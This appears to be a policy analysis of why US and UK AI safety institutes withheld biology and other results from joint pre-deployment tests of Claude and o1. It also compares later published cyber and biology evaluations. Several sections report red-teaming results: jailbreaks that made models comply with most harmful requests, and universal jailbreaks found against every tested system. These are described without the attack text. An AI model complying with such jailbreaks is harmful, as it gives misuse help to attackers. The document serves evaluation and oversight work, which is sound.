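In biology, UK AISI withheld even the total score. Concern about misuse can explain this only if the institute considers biology more dangerous to write about than hacking, and there is some evidence that it does. *Our Research Agenda*, which UK AISI wrote after changing its name in 2025, describes methods, sample work and future plans for its cyber research, but a footnote says the document will not cover details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning science that people can use for good or harm. This difference makes sense because software companies can use cyber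 results to find and fix flaws, while there is no equivalent way to fix people's vulnerability to a new pathogen.

UK AISI's other publications suggest a more specific rule, that it publishes biology scores when readers cannot connect them to a particular model. It did not name the models when it published the microbiology scores of February 2024. Three months later, it released partial results from tests that included chemistry and biology, and called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares unnamed models with PhD-level experts on writing laboratory procedures, and labels the procedures only "Protocol A (Bacteriology)", "Protocol B (Virology)" and "Protocol C (Chemistry)".

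UK AISI could not use a pseudonym in a joint report on a single named model. It could still have written that the model did better or worse than experts, which would have given an attacker less information than a score, but it chose to publish nothing.

The misuse explanation has two weaknesses. Hiding models' names gives limited protection, because an attacker can guess that the newest models are usually the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 have also been overtaken by much better models, so their biology scores would be of little use to an attacker now, yet UK AISI still has not published them. It may have had no reason to return to them. UK AISI does publish other work on biology. *Updates on AISI's work* lists two studies from 26 October 2026, one on filtering dangerous material out of protein models' training data and one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published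 papers.

### Protecting the tests

Disclosing test questions risks contamination, and it also lets a developer prepare a model for them, deliberately or not. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential to prevent such manipulation.

Private questions can leak during the test, because the evaluator usually has to send them to a model on the developer's computers, which may keep a log. In its account of early lessons, UK AISI therefore asks for "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not store the questions. The American centre is looking for a technical solution. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced research with a nonprofit on testing AI systems while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential.

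UK AISI gave contamination as one reason for keeping cyber tasks private. In the Claude report, it also compared Claude's scores on the 15 public tasks and the 32 private ones to check whether contamination had affected its results. If Claude had seen the public tasks or their solutions during training, it should have done better on them than on private tasks of the same difficulty.

Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks. The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute write that this "could be consistent with contamination", but they call the comparison highly uncertain for three reasons:

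- There were few tasks. If Claude solved about 70 per cent of each set, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 15 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 32), or about 14 percentage points. A gap of ten points could easily be chance.
- The two sets covered different mixes of tasks, so one may have suited Claude better.
- The people who rated the difficulty knew which tasks were public. For those tasks they also had information about how human competitors had done, so they may have rated the two sets differently.

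Under the same assumption about Claude's success rate, reducing the standard error to five points would take about 170 tasks of each kind. The comparison was still useful, because heavy contamination should have produced a large gap. UK AISI took it as some evidence that contamination did not cause its broad conclusions about Claude's abilities. It recommended a similar comparison for its software tests, which also mixed public and private tasks, but did not report one.

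Keeping a test secure is a good reason to withhold its questions, but a weak reason to withhold the total score. A developer who received scores repeatedly could slowly adjust a model to a hidden test, but one published score gives almost no help with that. If UK AISI had only wanted to protect its biology questions, it could have published the score without them, as it did for cyber.

### The developers' interests

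The institutes depended on the companies for access. An unreleased model, its abilities and its release date are all commercial secrets. Thurnherr argues that if an institute shares such information too widely, companies may stop cooperating where the law doesn't require them to. The institute might not know what to ask for.

UK AISI gave a code name to each main AI company and to each pre-deployment test. Only people on a named list could see the material for their part of the work.

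On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would research how to evaluate abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI, working closely with UK AISI, also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

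NIST's announcement includes nothing about confidentiality, the right to publish, or whether a company could review a report first. The text of neither agreement appears to be public. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, which would make the institute's access depend on goodwill. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the renegotiated versions reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and President Trump's AI action plan. Their terms on publication are not public either.

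Both developers saw the initial findings before release and had a chance to comment, but that doesn't show they could remove anything. The main omission is the biology results, which UK AISI withheld, so the American agreements are unlikely to explain it. UK AISI had its own voluntary arrangements with the companies, and the terms of those are just as unclear.

The Claude report includes plenty of embarrassing results, which we would not expect if the companies had controlled the reports. With UK AISI's jailbreak for the previous version, the upgraded Claude complied with harmful requests from HarmBench in 77.8 per cent of attempts. When each request was tried five times, Claude complied at least once with 97.8 per cent of the requests. The requests covered chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime and other illegal activities. A simple template also raised Claude's score for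 carrying out harmful tasks as an agent from 5.8 to 70.6 per cent.

The unfinished safety measures in the tested version of o1 are a likelier explanation for the report's missing safeguards section than the companies' interests. Those interests probably had more influence on the timing and tone of the reports. Both came out after the models' release, and both warn readers against using the scores to choose between products. The warning also has a scientific basis, since the testers had tuned their software for some models more than others.

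### Time and immature methods

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. UK AISI's system for dividing its work shows what can't be done on a short deadline.

| Level of testing | What it includes | Time needed |
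|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Work by hand to get the best from the model, new attacks and some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, and sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

UK AISI planned to move to a higher level of testing only when the quicker tests produced worrying or surprising results, and it called this system a work in progress. Starting with quick tests is still normal practice. In its summary of the Network's work in 2026, UK AISI reports that France's institute recommends light testing first, to see whether there is any reason to test more deeply.

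Lack of time could explain why US AISI used public benchmarks, which come with questions, answers and sometimes human scores. Its agreement with Anthropic became public only 54 days before the company released the upgraded Claude, and in that time the institute had to test the model and give Anthropic its initial findings. To test the model's knowledge of biological weapons, it would have needed specialists to write questions, check the answers and keep everything secure. Concern about misuse may have been another reason to avoid such questions, although US AISI could have asked them and kept the results private.

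Lack of time is a poor explanation for the British omission. UK AISI was almost a year old and had already tested models before their release. Before getting access to a new model, its staff wrote down their methods and the kinds of claims they expected to make, and reviewed draft reports. The institutes also state that UK AISI had biology findings. If it had only needed more time to check them, it could have published them at any point in the two years since.

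UK AISI might instead have doubted its biology methods. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. But it published its software results despite admitting problems with the data, and it could have published biology scores with similar warnings.

### Diplomacy

A government may hold back a result that would embarrass a company, an ally or its own institute, but there is little evidence of this. No institute has given diplomacy as a reason, and no leaked or official account describes a dispute over what to publish.

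Some of what the institutes published suggests that they weren't withholding results to avoid embarrassing member countries. The Network reported Singapore's unusually low score in the first joint exercise. In the second, it named the French company Mistral and described weaknesses in its model's safeguards, although France was a member. The third exercise fits that explanation better, because leaving the models unnamed spared the companies' home countries a public comparison, but it also suited the focus on methods.

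The American and British biology results may have disagreed, which UK AISI's later report makes plausible. Publishing both in one document would have required explaining the difference, which could have been embarrassing. Nothing shows that this influenced the decision, and different tests can easily give different results.

Governments can also share results without publishing them. When the American agreements were announced, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported Anthropic's account that UK AISI had shared its results on the June version of Claude with US AISI. Thurnherr recommends this kind of arrangement for the most sensitive material, including results from before a model's release. The two institutes could share this material with trusted allies but not with the whole Network. She would share testing standards and software freely, and decide case by case on detailed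 methods and on results after release. Her concern is that a leak could damage the companies' trust, increase the risk of misuse and weaken the US and UK's lead in AI. The Network's work on shared methods fits her advice, but she is an academic proposing a policy, so her paper is not evidence of what the governments decided.

### The Canadian institute's case for openness

In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), proposed general rules for these decisions in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. Readers cannot trust a result, compare it with others or use it in a decision unless they know how the evaluator got it. Openness also lets other researchers find mistakes and improve the tests.

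The Canadian institute asks evaluators to publish at least the following:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, since a test of ordinary users says little about determined criminals
- the method, including how the evaluator scored the answers and whether people checked the automated scores
- the exact version and settings of the model
- the limits and uncertainty of the results
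- any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

The institute illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. On a different set of similar questions, the model could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

The institute makes three exceptions. Evaluators should not publish dangerous datasets, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyber attacks. They should withhold details of successful jailbreaks that would help attackers. They should also keep back part of any benchmark, so they can test later models on questions those models were not trained on.

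Evaluators can withhold dangerous material and still report on the test. For a secret dataset, they should explain how they made and checked it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps invent some harmless examples. They can give more detail to trusted governments and testers, and developers may need the full findings to fix their models. The institute calls this layered approach selective disclosure.

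The joint reports meet most of these standards in their cyber testing. They give the purpose, methods, model versions and uncertainty, and they withhold private tasks and jailbreaks. They mention agreements with the companies but don't give the terms, so readers can't fully judge possible conflicts of interest. The British biology work falls far short of the standards. Under the Canadian rules, UK AISI could have told readers how many questions it asked, who wrote them, what general skills they covered and how it marked the answers, without printing any of the questions.

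The Canadian institute's proposal gives little guidance on when a score is itself too dangerous to publish, because its exceptions mostly concern the design of a test. UK AISI could accept every principle in the paper and still argue that publishing a biology score for a named model would help attackers. Under the proposal, the evaluator also decides what is sensitive and doesn't have to explain each omission or let anyone else review the decision. An institute could therefore use the exceptions to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

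The goals of transparency and preventing contamination also conflict. UK AISI calls the paper "a case for maximum transparency", but ISED acknowledges that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of their questions, and how large is still under debate. The more they withhold, the harder it is for outsiders to find errors like the one behind Singapore's low score. Sharing the withheld material with other institutes would help if they are allowed to see it and have time to check it.

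### How the reasons fit the omissions

In the table, "stated" means the responsible institute gave this reason for withholding that kind of material. "Inferred" means the reason fits the evidence but the institute has not given it. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for the reason, though it could still be true.

| What is missing | Misuse | Test security | Developers' interests | Time or immature methods | Diplomacy |
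|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's biology scores | Inferred | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| UK AISI's biology questions and methods | Inferred | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A US AISI test of biological weapons knowledge | Inferred | Unsupported | Unsupported | Inferred | Unsupported |
| The full text of UK AISI's private cyber tasks | Inferred | Stated | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
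| The names and wording of jailbreaks used on Claude | Inferred | Inferred | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Safeguard tests of o1 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Inferred | Unsupported |
| The American expert reviewers' opinions on o1 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Cyber scores from the Network's second exercise | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
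| Model names in the Network's third exercise | Unsupported | Unsupported | Inferred | Unsupported | Inferred |

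## Have governments and developers published results in the same domains elsewhere?

Governments and developers have published results in the same domains, both before and after the joint tests. UK AISI published chemistry and biology scores in May 2024, six months before the joint report on Claude. OpenAI published its own tests of whether o1 could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, shortly before the joint report in which UK AISI withheld its biology findings on the same model. Since then, both governments have published hacking scores for named models. Evaluators can therefore publish results in these domains, but they nearly always withhold something, which limits how far readers can use the results.

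| Results | Domains | Models named? | Main details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tests, May 2024 | Chemistry, biology, cyber, safeguards | No | Model names, private questions |
| OpenAI's tests of o1, December 2024 | CBRN, cyber | Yes | Private questions, full transcripts, some scores |
| UK trends report, December 2025 | Chemistry, biology, cyber, safeguards | No | Model names, methods for high-risk tasks |
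| US tests of GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber, biology safeguards | Yes | Biology questions and how many there were |
| US–UK tests of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber | Only the Chinese ones | Names of the strongest US models |

### The UK's results of May 2024

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five publicly available language models, identified by colour names. The models answered more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and how to automate or outsource laboratory work. Some questions were written as a novice might ask them, with a misconception the model had to notice, and others as an expert might, with specialist jargon. UK AISI described the questions in these general terms and printed none of them.

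Experts with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow more often gave incomplete answers. Purple beat the experts at suggesting approaches to advanced biology problems.

The comparison was less solid than the number of questions suggests, because only two or three experts answered each question in most subjects. UK AISI also used another model to grade the answers. That model almost never accepted a wrong answer as correct, but it identified partly correct answers less reliably. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the humans themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Yellow's main fault was giving partial answers, so the finding about Yellow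 depended on the type of grading the model did least reliably.

The cyber tests used 95 public challenges for school and university students, and ten private ones. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones.

UK AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model but identified the models to everyone else only by colour. It was evidently willing to say publicly that some models matched PhD-level experts in biology, a kind of statement it left out of the joint reports. One difference is that these five models were already on the market. The tests may also have become more sensitive by the autumn, because UK AISI was planning to work with government experts on the capabilities that matter most to national security.

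### OpenAI's own tests of o1

In its system card for o1, OpenAI rated the model's risks on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Under its rules, it could release a model only if the rating after safety measures was medium or below. It rated o1 medium for chemical and biological threats because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that o1 did not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because doing so takes laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

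| Test | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Questions on five stages, from the idea to the release | Good on four stages, poor on the first |
| Comparison with experts | 46 biologists compared answers by models with strong answers by experts | They preferred o1 for accuracy 75% of the time |
| Expert probing | Six biologists used o1 for a week | All found it significantly useful beyond the internet |
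| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | 59% |
| ProtocolQA without answer options | 108 questions, with 19 PhD scientists for comparison | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Design of new weapons | Outside experts tried 34 scenarios | 22 rated medium risk, 12 low |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Nine experts held 42 conversations with the model | 32 rated low risk, 10 medium |
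| Nuclear and radiological knowledge | 87 multiple-choice questions for experts | 70% |

The ProtocolQA questions come from the same set that US AISI used, but OpenAI removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic. How o1 compared with experts also depended on the test. Biologists preferred its long answers to those of experts, but it did worse than experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

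OpenAI ran some tests, including those with long answers and those on weapon design, on a research version of o1 without the final safety training. This version shows more of the model's ability because it refuses less, but the public never had access to it.

OpenAI's published results revealed more to potential attackers than UK AISI's did, and included results for each stage of making a biological threat. OpenAI withheld the private questions and the full transcripts, and left out its scores on several other biology and chemistry tests, including some public tests.

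In its nuclear tests, OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not assess certain steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's help. With that reservation, it rated the released model's nuclear and radiological risk as low.

The system card weakens the argument that UK AISI could publish nothing about o1's biology capabilities without helping attackers. After OpenAI's disclosures, a sentence placing o1 above or below experts would have added little to what was already public. A government's finding might still have been more sensitive, because it could draw on secret knowledge and would confirm the company's claim. The public had to rely on OpenAI's assessment of its own model, which OpenAI could release only if it rated the model medium or below.

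In cyber, readers could compare OpenAI's results for o1 with the governments'. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 13 per cent of the company's professional-level hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each, while US AISI reported that it solved 45 per cent of Cybench tasks with ten. The tasks differed, so both figures could be correct, but either figure alone would give readers a poor idea of what the model could do.

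Anthropic's announcement of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much briefer on this subject. The company wrote that it had evaluated the model for catastrophic risks and found its ASL-2 safety standard, the second level on its scale, still appropriate. That conclusion doesn't show how close the model came to the next level.

Outside evaluators have also published biology results on named models. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio spent a week testing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with the filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio reported that the model beat every human expert's score on its tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge.

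### The UK's trends report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Besides the question-and-answer scores, UK AISI gave several findings about practical laboratory work:

- Models first wrote feasible protocols for its biology tasks in late 2024. UK AISI graded the protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that an essential part was missing, and had a laboratory try out some of them.
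- Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9.
- Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid in online databases, but struggled to design the whole plasmid.
- By mid-2025, models also beat experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs.

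UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude and o1 in late 2024, when models first wrote feasible protocols. The report names no models, so readers cannot tell whether either was one of those that did. However, its charts place models by release date, which could sometimes let readers guess which model caused a jump.

The report also describes UK AISI's comparison of the safeguards on two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find an attack that made the older system answer a wide range of requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the newer system. UK AISI had found such attacks, called universal jailbreaks, against every system it had tested.

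During 2025, the British and American institutes each worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. UK AISI called its part "ongoing voluntary collaborations". Developers need the exact attack to repair the system, but the public can learn how long the attack took without seeing it.

### Later cyber results with names

In the trends report, UK AISI wrote that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent. Within five months of that report, UK AISI was publishing much higher scores on harder tasks and naming the models.

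UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them.

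These scores are near the limit of what the tests can measure. They also show why a model's name alone may not be enough to identify the version tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in six of ten attempts, while a version with the same name tested a few weeks earlier completed it in three.

UK AISI has not explained why it began naming models in its cyber results. It probably wants defenders to act on the results, since it publishes them with references to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

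### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, showing that the two governments could publish together on a sensitive domain within a week. The institutes presented a single set of results, whereas in 2024 each had reported its own.

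ExploitBench, one of two tests the institutes described, uses 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage, from triggering the faulty code to running any program on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

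The other test, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The institutes' main omission was the individual results of the strongest American models, which they did not name in the text. They gave only the average results for these models, so readers cannot see whether one was far ahead of the others. They also tested these models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would get less help from them than the testers did.

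The joint assessment has smaller gaps too. The institutes mentioned "public and private benchmarks" but described only these two tests, and published no transcripts. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference.

### Are foreign open-weight models easier to report on?

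An institute can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without asking the developer for access or agreeing to keep a release date secret. The American government also has a political reason to publish results on Chinese models. President Trump's AI action plan told CAISI to evaluate them for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate".

CAISI has released several such evaluations. In September, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers another evaluation, from 2026.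 These findings were probably easier to publish because they all favoured American products.

The developer's nationality doesn't fully explain which results get published, however. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda.

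CAISI has also published cyber results for named American models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores may have been more acceptable to publish because they served as a comparison for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

American and Chinese models are both foreign to the UK, which published cyber results on American models first. According to Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a separate British assessment. Shortly before that assessment, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model with named American models and put them four to seven months behind.

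In biology, CAISI was cautious about what it published even for a Chinese model that anyone could download. It asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions and reported that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But the test covered "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone. CAISI disclosed that its cyber safeguard test had 30 questions, but didn't say how many the biology test had. How much CAISI discloses therefore seems to depend more on the subject than on the model's nationality.

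The posts listed on UK AISI's website through late October 2026 include no later joint biology result. The two governments have publicly worked together again on cyber, but not on biology.

### What each way of hiding details costs the reader

In *STREAM* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They argue that the public needs to know what an evaluation tests, how the evaluator ran it and how the results affect decisions. Each way of hiding details leaves out some of this information.

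When a report doesn't name the models tested, readers learn what AI can do but cannot choose a safer product, check a company's claims or press it to improve. In May 2024, a model identified only as Green complied with up to 28 per cent of UK AISI's private harmful questions without any jailbreak. Its developer knew this, but its customers could not find out which model it was.

**Combined trends.** CAISI merges many test results into one capability score. Its method gives each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ, and estimates the chance of success as

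p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. CAISI rescales these levels so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91 per cent. The score makes it easy to compare models that took different tests. But two models with the same score may have different strengths, and a reader cannot tell whether a rise comes from harmless or dangerous skills. Kimi K3's combined cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it was much less certain than the others.

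Comparing models with human experts helps readers interpret scores on secret questions, but the result depends on who the experts were and how their answers were counted. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, o1 beat the median expert's 57 per cent but fell short of the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus, so OpenAI could truthfully have called it better or worse than experts. Relative scores can also sound more impressive than the absolute scores behind them. UK AISI reported that the best models were almost 90 per cent better than experts at laboratory troubleshooting. The experts scored 44 per cent, so the models scored about 84 per cent and still got roughly one question in six wrong.

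When evaluators publish their conclusions but not their questions, readers have to trust them about how hard the questions were, how closely they resembled work on a weapon and whether the answer key was right. The Canadian institute suggests publishing harmless examples, which would help readers judge difficulty and style but could not reveal mistakes in the secret questions.

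## What can a government that took no part learn from the published results?

Most governments have to judge a new model from what others publish. Suppose that in December 2024 an official in Brazil, which is not a member of the Network, read the two US–UK reports to advise a minister. The official would want to know whether each model was more capable than those already available, whether it could help someone make a weapon, whether its safeguards worked, and whether it was fit for release. The official would find a clear answer only to the question about safeguards, and only for Claude.

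### What the official could find out

An outside government can get a partial picture of Claude's capability from the published results. The institutes compared each new model with models already on the market, since a release changes little if people can already get similar help elsewhere. In the American software tests, Claude scored higher on average than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the American cyber tests, any gap between Claude and the best other model was smaller than the measurement error. An official could reasonably conclude that Claude was a modest improvement.

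This conclusion is stronger because the testers had tuned their software mainly for the two versions of Claude, and Claude still showed no clear lead in hacking. The early version of o1 handled tools badly, so a better one might have scored higher. The institutes also warn that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". Neither report included an open-weight model, so the official could not tell whether Claude or o1 was more capable than models anyone could download.

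The reports don't show whether the models could help with weapons, since UK AISI withheld its biology findings and US AISI did not test weapons knowledge. US AISI thinks multiple-choice tests are most useful when a model falls far short of trained experts, and that evaluators need other kinds of test when a model matches or beats them. With tools, Claude slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so this was where a government that took no part most needed further evidence. The o1 report added only a little, which was that most of the tested models scored lower on some of these questions when they had to answer without a list of options. Neither report included a study of people using the models in a laboratory.

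The safeguard results for Claude are much firmer, partly because one working attack shows that a safeguard can fail. UK AISI's main attack also left the model's abilities intact, as Claude scored 60.6 per cent on a set of hard science questions without the attack and 60.1 per cent with it.

The official could not tell whether Claude's safeguards had improved overall. With one public attack, the upgraded model complied with 60.7 per cent of requests within five tries, up from 35.7 per cent for its predecessor. With another, it complied with 19 per cent within twenty tries, down from 53 per cent. In these tests, the institutes also assessed only the model's own refusals, not other ways to prevent misuse, such as closing the accounts of people who abuse the service.

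The institutes published no safeguard results for o1. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends testing a model without its safety measures, to see how much harm is possible if they fail, and with them, to see whether they work. The institutes had a version of o1 without its full safety measures, so a safeguard test would have revealed little about the public version. The official would have had to rely on OpenAI's own system card.

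In both reports, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes write that readers should not take the results as an indication that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They describe the results as preliminary, partial and limited to a few domains at one point in time. Judging how large or likely a risk is would require information they did not collect.

A decision on release also depends on how much risk a country is willing to accept. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on cooperation between UK AISI and the EU's AI Office, notes that the two might set different thresholds for the same risk, and treats such choices as political, not scientific.

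### A lead of one task

In the Claude report, UK AISI gives the upgraded model a Pass@10 of 36 per cent on 14 apprentice-level cyber tasks, and its predecessor 29 per cent. This means the upgraded model solved five tasks and its predecessor four, so the apparent improvement of about a quarter comes from one task.

For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.357 × 0.643 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.128

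or about 13 percentage points. The lead is 7 points. In the o1 report, the institutes use a slightly different formula that divides by n − 1, but this still gives about 13 points.

A minister may find a range easier to understand, and the Canadian department ISED recommends reporting one. For a result of five out of 14, the 95 per cent range is about 16 to 61 per cent.

Both models attempted the same tasks, so it is fairer to compare them only on the tasks where their results differed. UK AISI names one apprentice-level task, SQL Injection 3, that the upgraded model solved and its predecessor did not. If the two had the same results on the other 13, the upgraded model's lead is 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, which is still weak evidence. If it kept solving one extra task in every 14, UK AISI would need about 50 tasks for the lead to reach two standard errors.

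On the apprentice-level tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities, the upgraded model scored 36 per cent and its predecessor 22 per cent. UK AISI describes this larger gap as within the margin of error.

### Two scores for o1

The US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute's report on o1 gives two different figures for the model's Pass@10 on apprentice-level cyber tasks, a discrepancy that no margin of error covers. The figure is 46 per cent in the summary of the cyber findings and 36 per cent of 13 tasks in the detailed results.

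A score of 36 per cent doesn't match any whole number of tasks solved out of 13. Four tasks would be 31 per cent, five would be 38 and six would be 46. It would fit five tasks out of 14 or four out of 11. The discrepancy matters because the summary shows o1 equal to Claude, which scored 46 per cent in the same report, while the detailed results show o1 behind.

The figure of 46 per cent fits the arithmetic better. UK AISI also gives 36 per cent as o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied that number into the overall result, but someone could equally have copied Claude's 46 per cent into the summary. The section on operating systems has a similar mistake. It reports a Pass@10 of 60 per cent on three tasks, but the only possible scores on three tasks are 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent.

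Claude's score also changed between the reports. It solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks in the first and, judging by the percentage, six of 13 in the second. UK AISI says it used 47 tasks both times and does not explain the change. It may have tested Claude again, changed the difficulty rating of a task, or both.

An outsider can't find the correct score for o1 because UK AISI didn't publish which 13 tasks it counted or what happened in each of the ten attempts at them. Most of its tasks are private, so another government can't rerun the test either. The report's bar chart can only show which score the institutes plotted. The Network was able to explain Singapore's low mathematics score because the teams could read each other's logs.

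UK AISI could have prevented this without revealing its tasks. It could have published a table listing "Task 1" to "Task 13", with the number of successful attempts at each. Any reader could then have worked out the score, and an attacker would have learned almost nothing.

### Tests that another government can repeat

US AISI published a table of Cybench results for each task, with the tasks' real names. Readers can count how many tasks each model solved and check the percentage. They can also tell from a similar table for the American software tests that the o1 averages leave out one task.

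Another government could run Cybench itself if the developer still offered the same version of the model, but its results might not match US AISI's exactly. US AISI had moved the benchmark to different software and fixed bugs in some tasks, and the report describes these changes only briefly. Claude's total also rose from 13 tasks to 14 when US AISI tested it again, so a difference of one or two tasks would not mean that either government had made a mistake.

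The tests an outsider can repeat, such as Cybench and LAB-Bench, are less closely related to the dangers that governments worry about. UK AISI's private cyber tasks are probably more relevant to an official worried about attacks, but the official can't repeat them and has to take the scores on trust.

Automated marking has a similar drawback. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance that evaluators who automate their tests may drift towards testing skills that a machine can easily score, which are only a proxy for the ability they care about. Public tests also stop being useful once leading models score near the top, as has largely happened with Cybench.

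Another institute could check some of the private material under controlled conditions. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, including members of the Network, hold the secret part of a benchmark and test models on it. It also lists Network members among those who could securely receive details of jailbreaks. This might help an official in Canada or Kenya, which belong to the Network, but an official in Brazil would still depend on what the institutes published.

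By February 2026, the Network's members had agreed that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable", according to UK AISI. They had also agreed that a non-specialist should be able to understand the main findings. NIST calls this agreement preliminary. UK AISI's apprentice-level score for o1 meets neither standard, although the institutes published it more than a year before the members announced the agreement.

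### How outside readers understood the reports

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, treated the Claude results as a failed safety test. It argued that in any other industry such a failure would lead to a product recall, delays to later versions and more investment in safety. It wanted Congress to formally authorise US AISI so that the institute could continue its work.
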